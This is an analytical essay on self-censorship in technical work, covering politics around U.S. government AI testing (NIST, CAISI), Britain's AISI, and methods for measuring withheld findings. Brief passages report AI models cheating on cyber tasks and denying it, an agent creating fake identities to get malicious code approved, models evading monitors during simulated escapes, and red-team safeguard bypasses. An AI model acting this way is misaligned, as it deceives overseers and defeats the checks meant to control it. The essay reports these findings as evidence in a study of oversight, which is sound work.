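Records could help distinguish a researcher's patience from permanent silence. The most useful would be dated records of her objections inside the company and the decisions that followed. If she objected to eight releases and the company delayed two for the reasons she gave, her influence is probably real. If there are no recorded objections, her silence has had no identifiable benefit.

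Writing down a condition in advance would be a stricter test. She could tell a trusted colleague that if the company releases a model that fails a particular safety evaluation, she will resign and explain why. If that happens and she stays quiet, she may have a good new reason, but she can no longer say she is only waiting for the right moment.

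## Government staff who test AI systems

Some governments now employ people to test AI models, often before release. Researchers who can't publish a finding from inside an AI company may hope that these testers will make the same discovery and announce it. But the testers can expect pressure from both politicians, who control their budgets and appointments, and the companies, which don't pay their salaries but usually decide whether to give them access to a model.

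The best-documented events took place at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement standards. Its small AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### A report that NIST never published

In autumn 2024 NIST was running a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) with help from Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers began with an online contest in red teaming, which here meant trying to make AI applications break their own rules. The contest was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held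 in person at a security conference in late October.

Four companies had applied to have their products tested at the conference. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists the products as Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Two teams of testers tried to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk. They also judged whether AI 600-1, NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI, was useful for such testing.

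The teams found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, some of which led a product to reveal personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the teams made or how serious each failure was. The testers also thought some of the risk categories in NIST's guide were too vague to use, which may have mattered more to companies that rely on the guide.

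NIST completed a report on the exercise but never published it. WIRED reported this in August 2025, about ten months after the conference. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST had withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

If these people are right, this is the clearest example in government AI testing of officials acting on a reaction they anticipated. Donald Trump had no authority over NIST until 20 January 2025, so nobody in his administration could have ordered the agency to do anything before then. Someone in the outgoing government would have had to guess what the next one would dislike.

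The guess was partly right. In July 2025 the new administration published an AI action plan that called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from its risk framework. A report using these terms might well have annoyed the new officials. But the same plan called for red teaming of the kind the report described, so they had less reason to object to the testing itself.

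People close to the exercise have offered other explanations. One participant suspected that officials suppressed the report because they objected to DEI topics. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in stopping AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Both explanations fit the months after the inauguration better than the weeks before it. A former NIST employee also said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, so fear of Trump can't explain all of the delay. The report also criticised NIST's own guide, and an agency may be reluctant to publish such criticism under any president.

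NIST still released other work on AI during the transition, so whatever held back the conference report did not stop everything. Its AI Safety Institute published two joint evaluations with its British counterpart, in November and December 2024, and a second draft of guidelines in January 2025. NIST's news list includes all three.

The online part of the programme did lead to a publication under the Trump administration, a November 2025 report on the ARIA pilot (NIST, 2025). Testers tried to get chatbots to give away television plots, suggest unsuitable meals or invent travel directions, which NIST had chosen as harmless stand-ins for leaks of private information, harmful bias and confident falsehoods. In one set of judgements, annotators decided that an application had broken its rules in 49 of 267 cases. The published examples refer to "Application A", "B" and "C". The conference exercise,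 by contrast, dealt with real disinformation and privacy risks in products from known companies. Political caution could explain why NIST published one report and not the other, but so could a wish to spare those companies embarrassment.

The evidence is fairly strong for two of the four conditions for self-censorship. A completed report existed, and Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom worked for Humane Intelligence, later called the results "scientifically significant". Evidence for the other two comes from anonymous sources, who have not publicly said what penalty NIST expected or who decided to drop the report. If a manager told the authors to drop it, they were following orders, and only the manager was acting in anticipation of Trump. The case probably counts as self-censorship by the agency, but perhaps not by the people who wrote the report.

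Kennedy and colleagues discussed the exercise at the same conference a year later, but attributed it to Humane Intelligence and "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". They also thanked their colleagues at NIST, so the partner was not hard to identify. They may have agreed not to name it, or they may have been cautious.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June, NIST (2025) announced that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would turn the institute into CAISI, industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The same announcements listed acting heads for at least six NIST offices, including finance and legal. This suggests a lot of turnover among NIST's leaders, but it doesn't show how many AI testers left.

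In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, and Chris Fall took over. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company.

In May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department then removed the section of its website that described them, without explaining why. The text of the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is still available on a commercial press-release service.

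On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the halt as a pause while officials carried out a new executive order on AI, and part of a White House dispute over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

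Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

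Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce Department official told Mills that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head.

In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain these events. Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had "ousted" both Burns and Fall, but the Commerce Department described Fall's departure as a resignation. Khanna also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped including findings about propaganda and censorship in its evaluations of Chinese models, even though Trump's action plan had called for them.

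The events at NIST and CAISI belong under different labels.

| Event | Best label | What is still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST withholds its report on the 2024 exercise | Probably self-censorship by the agency | Who decided, and what penalty they expected |
| The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, June 2025 | Signal to staff | Whether anyone dropped or changed a study in response |
| The White House removes Burns, April 2026 | Signal to staff | The official reason |
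| Commerce removes web pages about company agreements, May 2026 | Signal to staff at most, since the pages contained no findings | Who asked for the removal, and why |
| The administration tells CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, June 2026 | Ordered suppression, except where publication would help an attacker | The exact wording, and when the pause ends |
| Fall resigns, July 2026 | None of these, on the public evidence | Fall's own reasons |
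| Propaganda findings disappear from evaluations of Chinese models, summer 2026 | Unclear | Whether CAISI still ran the tests |

Burns's removal suggested that a past employer could end someone's career at CAISI, but it didn't show staff which findings were dangerous to report. The June order was much more specific.

Fear of the White House is a weak explanation for the missing propaganda findings, because the White House had asked for that work. CAISI may have had too few people to do it, or may have prioritized work on cyberattacks. Staff might also have worried that a section on misinformation would look like the kind of work the administration wanted to end, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

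No CAISI employee appears to have said publicly that they dropped or softened an evaluation for fear of a penalty. To establish that someone dropped or softened one for that reason, an investigator would need a draft, a rejected proposal or a former tester's account, and some evidence of the motive. Transformer's two sources said testing and research continued much as before.

The June order also made self-censorship harder to find. If staff can't publish a report, any softening would happen in reports to other officials, which outsiders never see. Staff may also have had little hope of influencing those officials, and so less reason to risk writing bluntly. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models days before the government's June restrictions took them offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

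### The case for secrecy

The administration had security reasons for restricting what CAISI published. The executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Budd, it also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

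A full evaluation could help an attacker. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that it can measure the worst the models can do. A foreign intelligence service might learn from the results which model was most worth stealing, or which weaknesses the developer had yet to fix. Publishing the test questions would also spoil the test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations with the US government, pointed out that models learn tests that circulate widely.

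These are good reasons to withhold details, but they apply less well to a summary. In July CAISI and its British counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own if told to and given initial access. The two governments evidently thought the value of this warning outweighed the help it might give criminals.

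One can reasonably argue for treating American models differently. The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards for every customer at once, so keeping a flaw secret for a few weeks gives the company time to fix it, whereas nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But this argument justifies only a delay, after which the government could publish the result.

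By the standard applied to the levee, secrecy is legitimate when the people who can act on a finding still receive it. An AI developer may receive a classified assessment if the director of the NSA agrees. A hospital choosing between two models could use a summary to buy the safer one, but it won't receive anything.

### What CAISI still publishes

Some publication continued after the June order. On 17 July, CAISI released an evaluation, completed nine days earlier, of another Chinese model. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable freely downloadable model when it was released. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about seven months old. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

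The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. On the simulated 32-step network attack, the Chinese model reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The text doesn't name those American models or the companies that make them.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in October Scale AI, one of CAISI's partners, released a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the unit and tried on roughly 30 leading models. The questions covered chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses. The models usually answered even when they identified the possible danger, a result that is unflattering to their developers.

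By then the unit had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". In late November the unit's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed unclassified evaluations among its duties, and the assessment it displayed was of GLM-5.2. On 5 December NIST's list of AI news included new guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, open for comment until 22 February 2027. It showed no new evaluation devoted to an American model. The list also omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, so this isn't conclusive, but the administration doesn't appear to have announced an end to the pause.

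The process that may replace CAISI's public reports is secret. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

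While the pause lasts, the public cannot infer anything about an American model's safety from CAISI's silence, because CAISI would have to stay silent whatever it found.

CAISI was already keeping most of its evaluation results private before the White House ordered it to stop publishing them, so the order reduced what the public could see by less than it might seem. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes a "public track record of more than forty evaluations". But in May, CAISI said only that it had completed more than 40, including some of models that companies had not released. NIST's news list from before the order shows only a handful of published evaluations, and the recent ones were mostly of Chinese models.

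### Testing borrowed models

One possible reason is that CAISI depends on American developers for access to their models. Its agreements with them are voluntary, and no law obliges a company to act on its findings. Anyone can download the Chinese models it has written about most. If testers feared losing access, they would probably be more frank about those models than about the American ones.

CAISI's record fits that pattern, but it would also fit a unit following its instructions to assess foreign AI and the state of international competition. Since June, the order has provided a third explanation. Readers can't tell from CAISI's publications which of the three matters most.

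Testers can fear losing access even if nobody has threatened them. Suppose a company is likely to lend a government laboratory ten models over the next few years, and the testers expect to find one serious flaw in each, which the company will fix. They have just finished testing the first model and could publish a harsh report on it. If they think there is a 30% chance that the company would then stop lending, publishing reduces the expected number of fixes by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. A conscientious tester might decide against publishing, much as a worried researcher might stay quiet to keep her influence inside a company.

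The risk may be smaller than testers think, because companies also benefit from government testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreements with American and British testers as a way to build public confidence in AI. A company that withdrew after one bad report would lose some of that confidence. If the testers put the chance of withdrawal at 5%, the expected loss from publishing falls to 0.45 repairs.

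The agreements could settle who controls publication, but little about their terms is public. CAISI's May announcement says its agreements cover testing before and after release, information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and work in classified settings. It doesn't say whether CAISI may publish without a company's consent, or whether the company can review a draft first.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has disclosed slightly more about one of its arrangements, a research partnership with Google DeepMind. AISI says the partnership includes shared data and joint publications on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI's effect on the economy. Joint authors normally have to agree on a text, so DeepMind probably has some say over those papers. This doesn't mean DeepMind can change AISI's independent evaluations.

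Letting a company remove trade secrets or correct factual errors in a report on its model would be normal. If it could also remove a conclusion, the published report would be a much weaker guide to the model's safety, and readers would have no way of knowing that anything was missing.

### The British comparison

Like CAISI, AISI relies on companies to lend it unreleased models and is not independent of politicians, since it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But while CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, AISI had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer.

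AISI has repeatedly published unflattering results. In July 2026 it reported that all five leading models it had examined for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In early August it disclosed that agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken harmful actions during its own tests. One created false online identities to get a human to approve malicious code. According to The Indian Express, the British government said the actions had failed and AISI had quickly stopped them.

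In December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

Transformer reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately and received no public credit.

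AISI's record shows that a government laboratory can depend on companies to lend it models and still criticise those companies. It also weakens the argument that any public summary of an American model's dangerous behaviour would be reckless, because a close ally that works with its own cybersecurity agency has published several.

But the comparison with AISI can't show that fear explains CAISI's silence, because the two bodies also differ in other ways, as Gary and East Chicago did. CAISI is under an order not to publish, and AISI apparently isn't. AISI also has three times the staff, so it will usually have more to publish.

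Politics also makes it easier for AISI to be critical. Britain has no major AI developer, so a damaging report about an American model doesn't hurt a leading British company. AISI is also well connected, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. After the August disclosure, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that identifying and sharing such behaviour was what AISI was for. AISI would find it harder to be candid if it discovered that a British ministry had bought an unsafe AI system. The August disclosure posed some of the same difficulty, because it concerned a problem in AISI's own testing.

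Outsiders don't know how many critical findings AISI has withheld, particularly on subjects that embarrass ministers or a company whose next model it wants to test. They also don't know how many unflattering papers OpenAI has withheld.

In September 2026, AISI faced the threat that it might not receive new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. AISI said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

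In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he was confident access would continue, but conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's December report included tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, so AISI had evidently regained access to at least one of the company's unreleased models.

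The reported request came less than two months after AISI's disclosure about the American agents. Nobody has shown that the two were connected, and a wish to review powerful models at home first would be enough to explain the request. But a British tester could easily suspect a link and write the next report more gently. The December report is some evidence against this, because AISI published it after learning how easily Washington could interrupt its access. Only a comparison with the drafts would show whether AISI softened it.

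## How silence can be measured

Outsiders usually have to estimate how much analysis goes missing because they rarely see the drafts. A tax authority can estimate hidden income by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, but researchers can't sample withheld findings this way because nobody has a list of them. The experts who could supply that list have a reason not to, usually the same fear that led them to withhold the findings.

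Researchers can try to measure fear, self-censorship that people admit to, or withholding that others can observe, and the results may differ widely. Suppose a state employs 200 hydrologists. In an anonymous survey, 120 (60%) say they would fear for their budget if they published something a senator disliked, and 50 (25%) say they have held back or softened a finding for that reason. An auditor then searches every hydrologist's computer and finds that 30 hydrologists (15%) shelved a draft with no technical objection on file. Many of those who are afraid publish anyway, or never find anything the senator would dislike. The count of shelved drafts misses anyone who stopped before writing and includes some people who merely lost interest.

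### Asking people directly

Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) is one of the largest recent surveys to ask about research that academics avoid. In autumn 2025 the organisation, which studies higher education, emailed 225,663 addresses at American colleges and universities. It reported a response rate of 2.98%, but the 4,003 responses it kept for analysis were only 1.8% of the number of addresses.

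Respondents ticked the statements that applied to them, including one that said "I have avoided pursuing certain topics" in the past five years due to changes in state law or policy. Twenty percent of all respondents ticked it, as did 29% of those in the 21 states with laws or policies restricting how universities handle subjects such as race and gender.

The laws probably account for less than the full 29%. If about 40% of respondents worked in those states, roughly the states' share of the US population, then about 14% of respondents elsewhere must have ticked the statement too. Some of them may have moved or faced other state policies, and some may have been expressing general unhappiness with politics.

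But the answers seem to reflect more than unhappiness. Compared with social scientists, mathematicians had a little over a third of the odds of reporting that they avoided a topic, and education researchers had more than double the odds. Mathematicians have political opinions too, but their work is rarely about race or gender.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has surveyed US federal scientists since the mid-2000s. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 survey, which went to 63,248 email addresses at 16 agencies. Only 4,211 people answered, a response rate of 6.67%. Rates at individual agencies ranged from about 2% to 19%, and Goldman and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative.

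One statement in that survey measures whether scientists believed they could openly express concerns about their agency's work "without fear of retaliation". Another measures whether they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, "though I was not explicitly told to avoid them". Those last words separate self-censorship from ordered suppression, a distinction many surveys don't make. But the statement combines two very different acts. A scientist who dropped a study of sea levels and one who wrote "extreme weather" instead of "climate change" would both agree with it.

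In a statement carried by Common Dreams (2018), the group said hundreds of scientists had reported censoring themselves to avoid becoming a political target. There were 4,211 respondents, so "hundreds" could mean from about 5% to 24% of them.

In Canada, a union of government professionals surveyed federal scientists in 2013 and published the results as *The Big Chill*. It invited about 15,400 members, and 4,069 (26%) replied. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex, 2020) surveyed more than 500 scholars who study China. About 9% said that in the previous ten years the Chinese authorities had "taken them for tea", a euphemism for an interview with officials.

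Only one of the figures in this table measures self-censorship by the people who answered.

| Survey | Statement, shortened | Share agreeing | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ithaka S+R, the 21 states | State law limits my research | 48% | Perceived restriction |
| Ithaka S+R, the 21 states | I have avoided certain topics because of state law | 29% | Reported self-censorship |
| Canadian scientists | I would face retaliation if I spoke publicly about a departmental decision that could harm health or safety | 86% | Fear |
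| Canadian scientists | Someone asked me to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% | Reported ordered suppression |
| China scholars | Self-censorship is a concern in the field | Nearly 70% | Belief about the field |

Survey questions also have to specify whom people were afraid of. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones, and links this to colleagues' willingness to discriminate against them. Asking only "Have you self-censored?" would group these academics with people who fear a legislature.

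### Who answers

People with a grievance may be more willing than others to answer a survey about political pressure, and frightened people may not respond. The Wildlife Society warned that a survey on how recent federal policies had affected ecological work may have drawn more responses from the people those policies had hurt most, and that government employees and immigrants may have avoided it for fear of retaliation.

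People also ignore surveys for more ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a survey of AI researchers because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such surveys probably attract people who get less email and people who are keen to be heard.

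Small differences in willingness to answer a survey can produce large errors. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 experts have withheld a finding, so the true share is 20%. Of the other 8,000, 2% answer, which gives 160 responses. If those who withheld something are angry and 4% of them answer, that adds 80 responses, and the survey estimate is 33%. If they are frightened and only 1% answer, that adds 20, and the estimate is 11%. Both surveys would have a response rate of around 2%. Sending out ten times as many invitations would narrow the margins of error but leave the estimates at 33% and 11%.

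When few people answer a survey, the true share who censor themselves could be almost anything. About 800 people told Ithaka S+R that they had avoided a topic. The true share on the mailing list would be 0.4% if none of the people who didn't answer had done so, and almost 99% if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling them out requires assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

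Promises of confidentiality may help less than hoped. Goldman and colleagues let federal scientists reply on paper or by telephone in case they distrusted the web form, but only 33 of the 4,211 respondents did. This may be because few scientists distrusted the form, or because those who did distrusted the whole survey.

### List experiments

A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and give one group a list of harmless statements and the other the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

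Suppose 500 experts count how many of four harmless statements are true of them, and another 500 do the same with a fifth statement added, "I withheld a finding". The first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the extra 0.3 comes from the fifth statement, and an estimated 30% of the experts withheld a finding.

This privacy costs a lot of precision, because the counts also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the fifth statement. If the standard deviation is 1 in each group, then

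standard error = √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 12 percentage points either way. The true share could easily be 18% or 42%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points, and a list experiment would need around 17,000 people to match it. Direct questions still give the wrong answer if people lie, so the choice is between a vague estimate and one that may be precisely wrong.

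If all four harmless statements are true of someone who withheld a finding, her honest answer of 5 reveals that she withheld it. Including two harmless statements that can't both be true, such as "I am an only child" and "I have an older sister", prevents this.

The sensitive statement needs even more careful wording, because "I withheld a finding" would also be true of an engineer who kept a security flaw secret for good reason, and of the hydrologist who was waiting for a broken gauge to be repaired. A better version would be "I held back a finding I believed was sound because I expected someone outside my organisation to punish us for it." Even then, an expert who has since persuaded herself that her finding was weak won't count it. A list experiment also misses people who never open the survey.

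### Counting publications

Publication counts can help measure self-censorship without relying on researchers to admit to it. They must be compared with counts for another topic, as the dispute over firearm papers showed. If the number of papers on the sensitive topic falls behind the number on a similar but safer one, the gap roughly estimates how many papers are missing. It doesn't show whether fear, money or research fashion caused the shortfall, and a softened paper counts the same as a blunt one.

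Kempner (2008) found in *The Chilling Effect* that researchers can also disguise work instead of dropping it. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH research grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, which a conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on the list, and cancelled none.

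Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and then surveyed all 162 in 2006. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed provocative words from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Researchers assumed that the lobbying group had found their grants by searching a public database for keywords. They said that NIH staff often recommended the changes.

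Those changes make keyword searches unreliable. Suppose the NIH funded 100 studies of sexual behaviour before the controversy and 90 afterwards, and half of the 90 avoided the usual words. A search would find only 45 of the later studies, an apparent fall of 55%, when the real fall was 10%.

Changing a title doesn't withhold a finding, and most of the researchers who did it considered it cosmetic. More seriously, 17% said they had dropped studies or not renewed them, and another 7% had reframed a study to make it less sensitive. One team was far enough along to have received reviewers' comments on a proposal concerning men who have sex with men, but put off resubmitting it. Four of the 82 said they had changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy.

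Kempner's response rate of 51% makes the survey much more informative than its size suggests. The 17% who dropped studies are about 14 people. If none of the nonrespondents had dropped a study, the share among all 162 would be 9%, and if all of them had, it would be 58%. That range is wide but far narrower than 0.4% to 99%. Kempner also saw errors in both directions during the survey. Three people declined to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic.

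### Before and after a shock

Kempner studied scientists' reactions to a sudden threat after the fact, so they had to recall decisions from two or three years earlier. The study also had no comparison group of similar scientists whose grants had stayed off the list. For these reasons, Kempner says the study can't establish that the controversy caused the self-censorship.

A stronger design compares the change where the shock hit with the change over the same period somewhere it didn't. Suppose the hydrologist's state published 40 reports on natural hazards in the year before the senator cut the geologist's budget and 28 in the year after. In a neighbouring state without a cut, the number fell from 40 to 36, perhaps because both states had a quiet year for floods. The number fell by 12 in the first state and 4 in the second, so the cut may explain 8 of the missing reports, assuming the two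 states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Those 8 would also include reports that the geologist could no longer afford to write, so a careful researcher would count only reports from offices that kept their money.

The repeated surveys of federal scientists come close to this design. Goldman and colleagues found more reports of political interference in 2018 than in earlier years at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Fish and Wildlife Service, but not at the CDC or the Food and Drug Administration. All four agencies had the same new president, so a general dislike of Donald Trump among scientists can't easily explain the difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* reports mostly positive views in the next survey, which went to more than 46,000 scientists at six agencies in 2022, under President Biden. However, different people answered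 each time, and a scientist who quit in 2017 was in neither the 2018 nor the 2022 sample.

Studies of this kind only detect change. They would have missed Gary's long silence about air pollution, because no sudden event had started it.

### Leaked and compelled documents

Documents can reveal the withheld finding itself, as NASA's leaked status report on propellant depots and the draft of Google's paper on recommendation systems did. Dated drafts can show that an analysis existed and that somebody removed part of it, and emails occasionally show why.

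Leaked documents can't show how often analysts censor themselves, because the leaker chooses which ones to release. Documents that a court, a legislature or a freedom-of-information law forces an organisation to release can come closer to a fair sample. For example, an inspector could draw 100 reports at random from a flood office's files, compare each first draft with the published version, and count how many had lost a number. The people who wrote the reports could then explain the changes, since many would be ordinary corrections.

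People write less down when they know that others may read their files. Someone who expects a subpoena can raise a doubt by telephone or keep it to herself. Compelled documents are therefore most useful for finding objections that people were willing to put in writing, such as those of the FAA's specialists, and are most likely to miss self-censorship by the most cautious people.

### Staff at AI companies

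No good estimate exists of how many safety researchers at AI companies have withheld a technical finding, or how many government testers have.

AIWI has designed a survey that could help measure this silence. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers the concerns they could raise, the barriers to raising them and how their companies respond. AIWI has promised a report, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

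The survey's design shows how hard it is to protect frightened respondents while keeping impostors out. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI checks that they work at AI companies by asking trivia questions that only insiders could answer. AIWI promises that it collects no metadata, but it also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" for signs of bad faith. The contradiction may have a harmless explanation, but a nervous employee who noticed it might close the page. A meaningful response rate will also be hard to calculate, because anyone at the six companies can take part.

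A second survey asks junior researchers at AI safety organisations what they withhold from senior colleagues. *“Prestige Tax”* (James-Hartree, 2026) called for participants on 17 April, and no findings had appeared by early December. Even a successful survey would mostly measure deference to prestigious colleagues, not fear of a powerful outsider.

In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). When the agency asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

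The 82% figure is not a reliable estimate of withheld safety findings. It can't be judged without knowing how many people answered and how the agency found them. The question also covers far more than safety, including a worry that a product demonstration exaggerates what the software can do. Keeping quiet once in a meeting is also very common. James-Hartree cites a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, in which 85% of the 40 employees interviewed had held back something important from a supervisor. The sample was small, but the result suggests that 82% wouldn't make AI companies unusual.

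Large academic surveys of AI researchers mostly miss the people in question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They studied what researchers worry about, not what they have withheld. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Recruiting authors also favours people whose employers let them publish, and excludes any researcher whose company blocked all her papers.

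Interviews provide better evidence of a gap between what AI staff say privately and publicly. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that it was now "just public-facing". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies, six of whom said that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development. Those workers were evidently speaking up at work. But the debate was about the industry's direction, so it doesn't indicate how many test results anyone had withheld.

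A list experiment would probably not give a clear answer, because there are too few people to ask. If a company had 200 safety researchers and all of them took part, with 100 in each group, the margin of error would be about 28 points either way, assuming the same standard deviation as before. A direct question could give a narrower range if nearly everybody answered it. If 160 of the 200 replied and 32 of them said they had withheld a finding, the true share would be between 16% and 36% whatever the other 40 had done, provided the 160 told the truth.

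## What helps dissenting analysis reach decision-makers

Nobody knows how much technical analysis is lost to fear, but organisations have tried for decades to get unwelcome findings past people who are afraid to pass them on. Their remedies change at least one of four things: the penalty for speaking, the chance that anyone identifies the speaker, the range of dissent an organisation permits, and the number of people who must agree before a finding circulates. The first three correspond to severity, surveillance and tolerance in the model by Daymude and colleagues. The number of people matters because each of them can weaken the finding, as each of the four people who handled the hydrologist's draft could.

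### Going round the chain of approval

In that example, each of the four people passed a serious warning along 80% of the time, so it got through all of them 41% of the time. Suppose the flood office lets the hydrologist send her original finding straight to the county planner if any of the other three blocks it, and she does so in half of those cases. The warning then reaches the planner 60% of the time. If the hydrologist is so nervous that she uses the new route in only one in ten of those cases, the warning gets through 45% of the time, hardly more often than before.

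The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, gives employees two formal ways to dissent. Employees who disagree with a draft that needs their approval can file a non-concurrence, which stays attached to the document until a manager signs it. Employees who disagree with a settled position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of three, including one member from a list the employee suggests, reviews the opinion. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official and ask the NRC to publish the file.

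Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed that their safety equipment could withstand shaking from nearby faults. Peck lost before the panel and on appeal, but his argument reached the top of the NRC intact, and the agency published the file in 2014. By the agency's numbering, his was only the second such opinion that year. The low number could mean that NRC staff seldom disagree with settled decisions, that they win most arguments earlier, or that they fear filing would hurt their careers.

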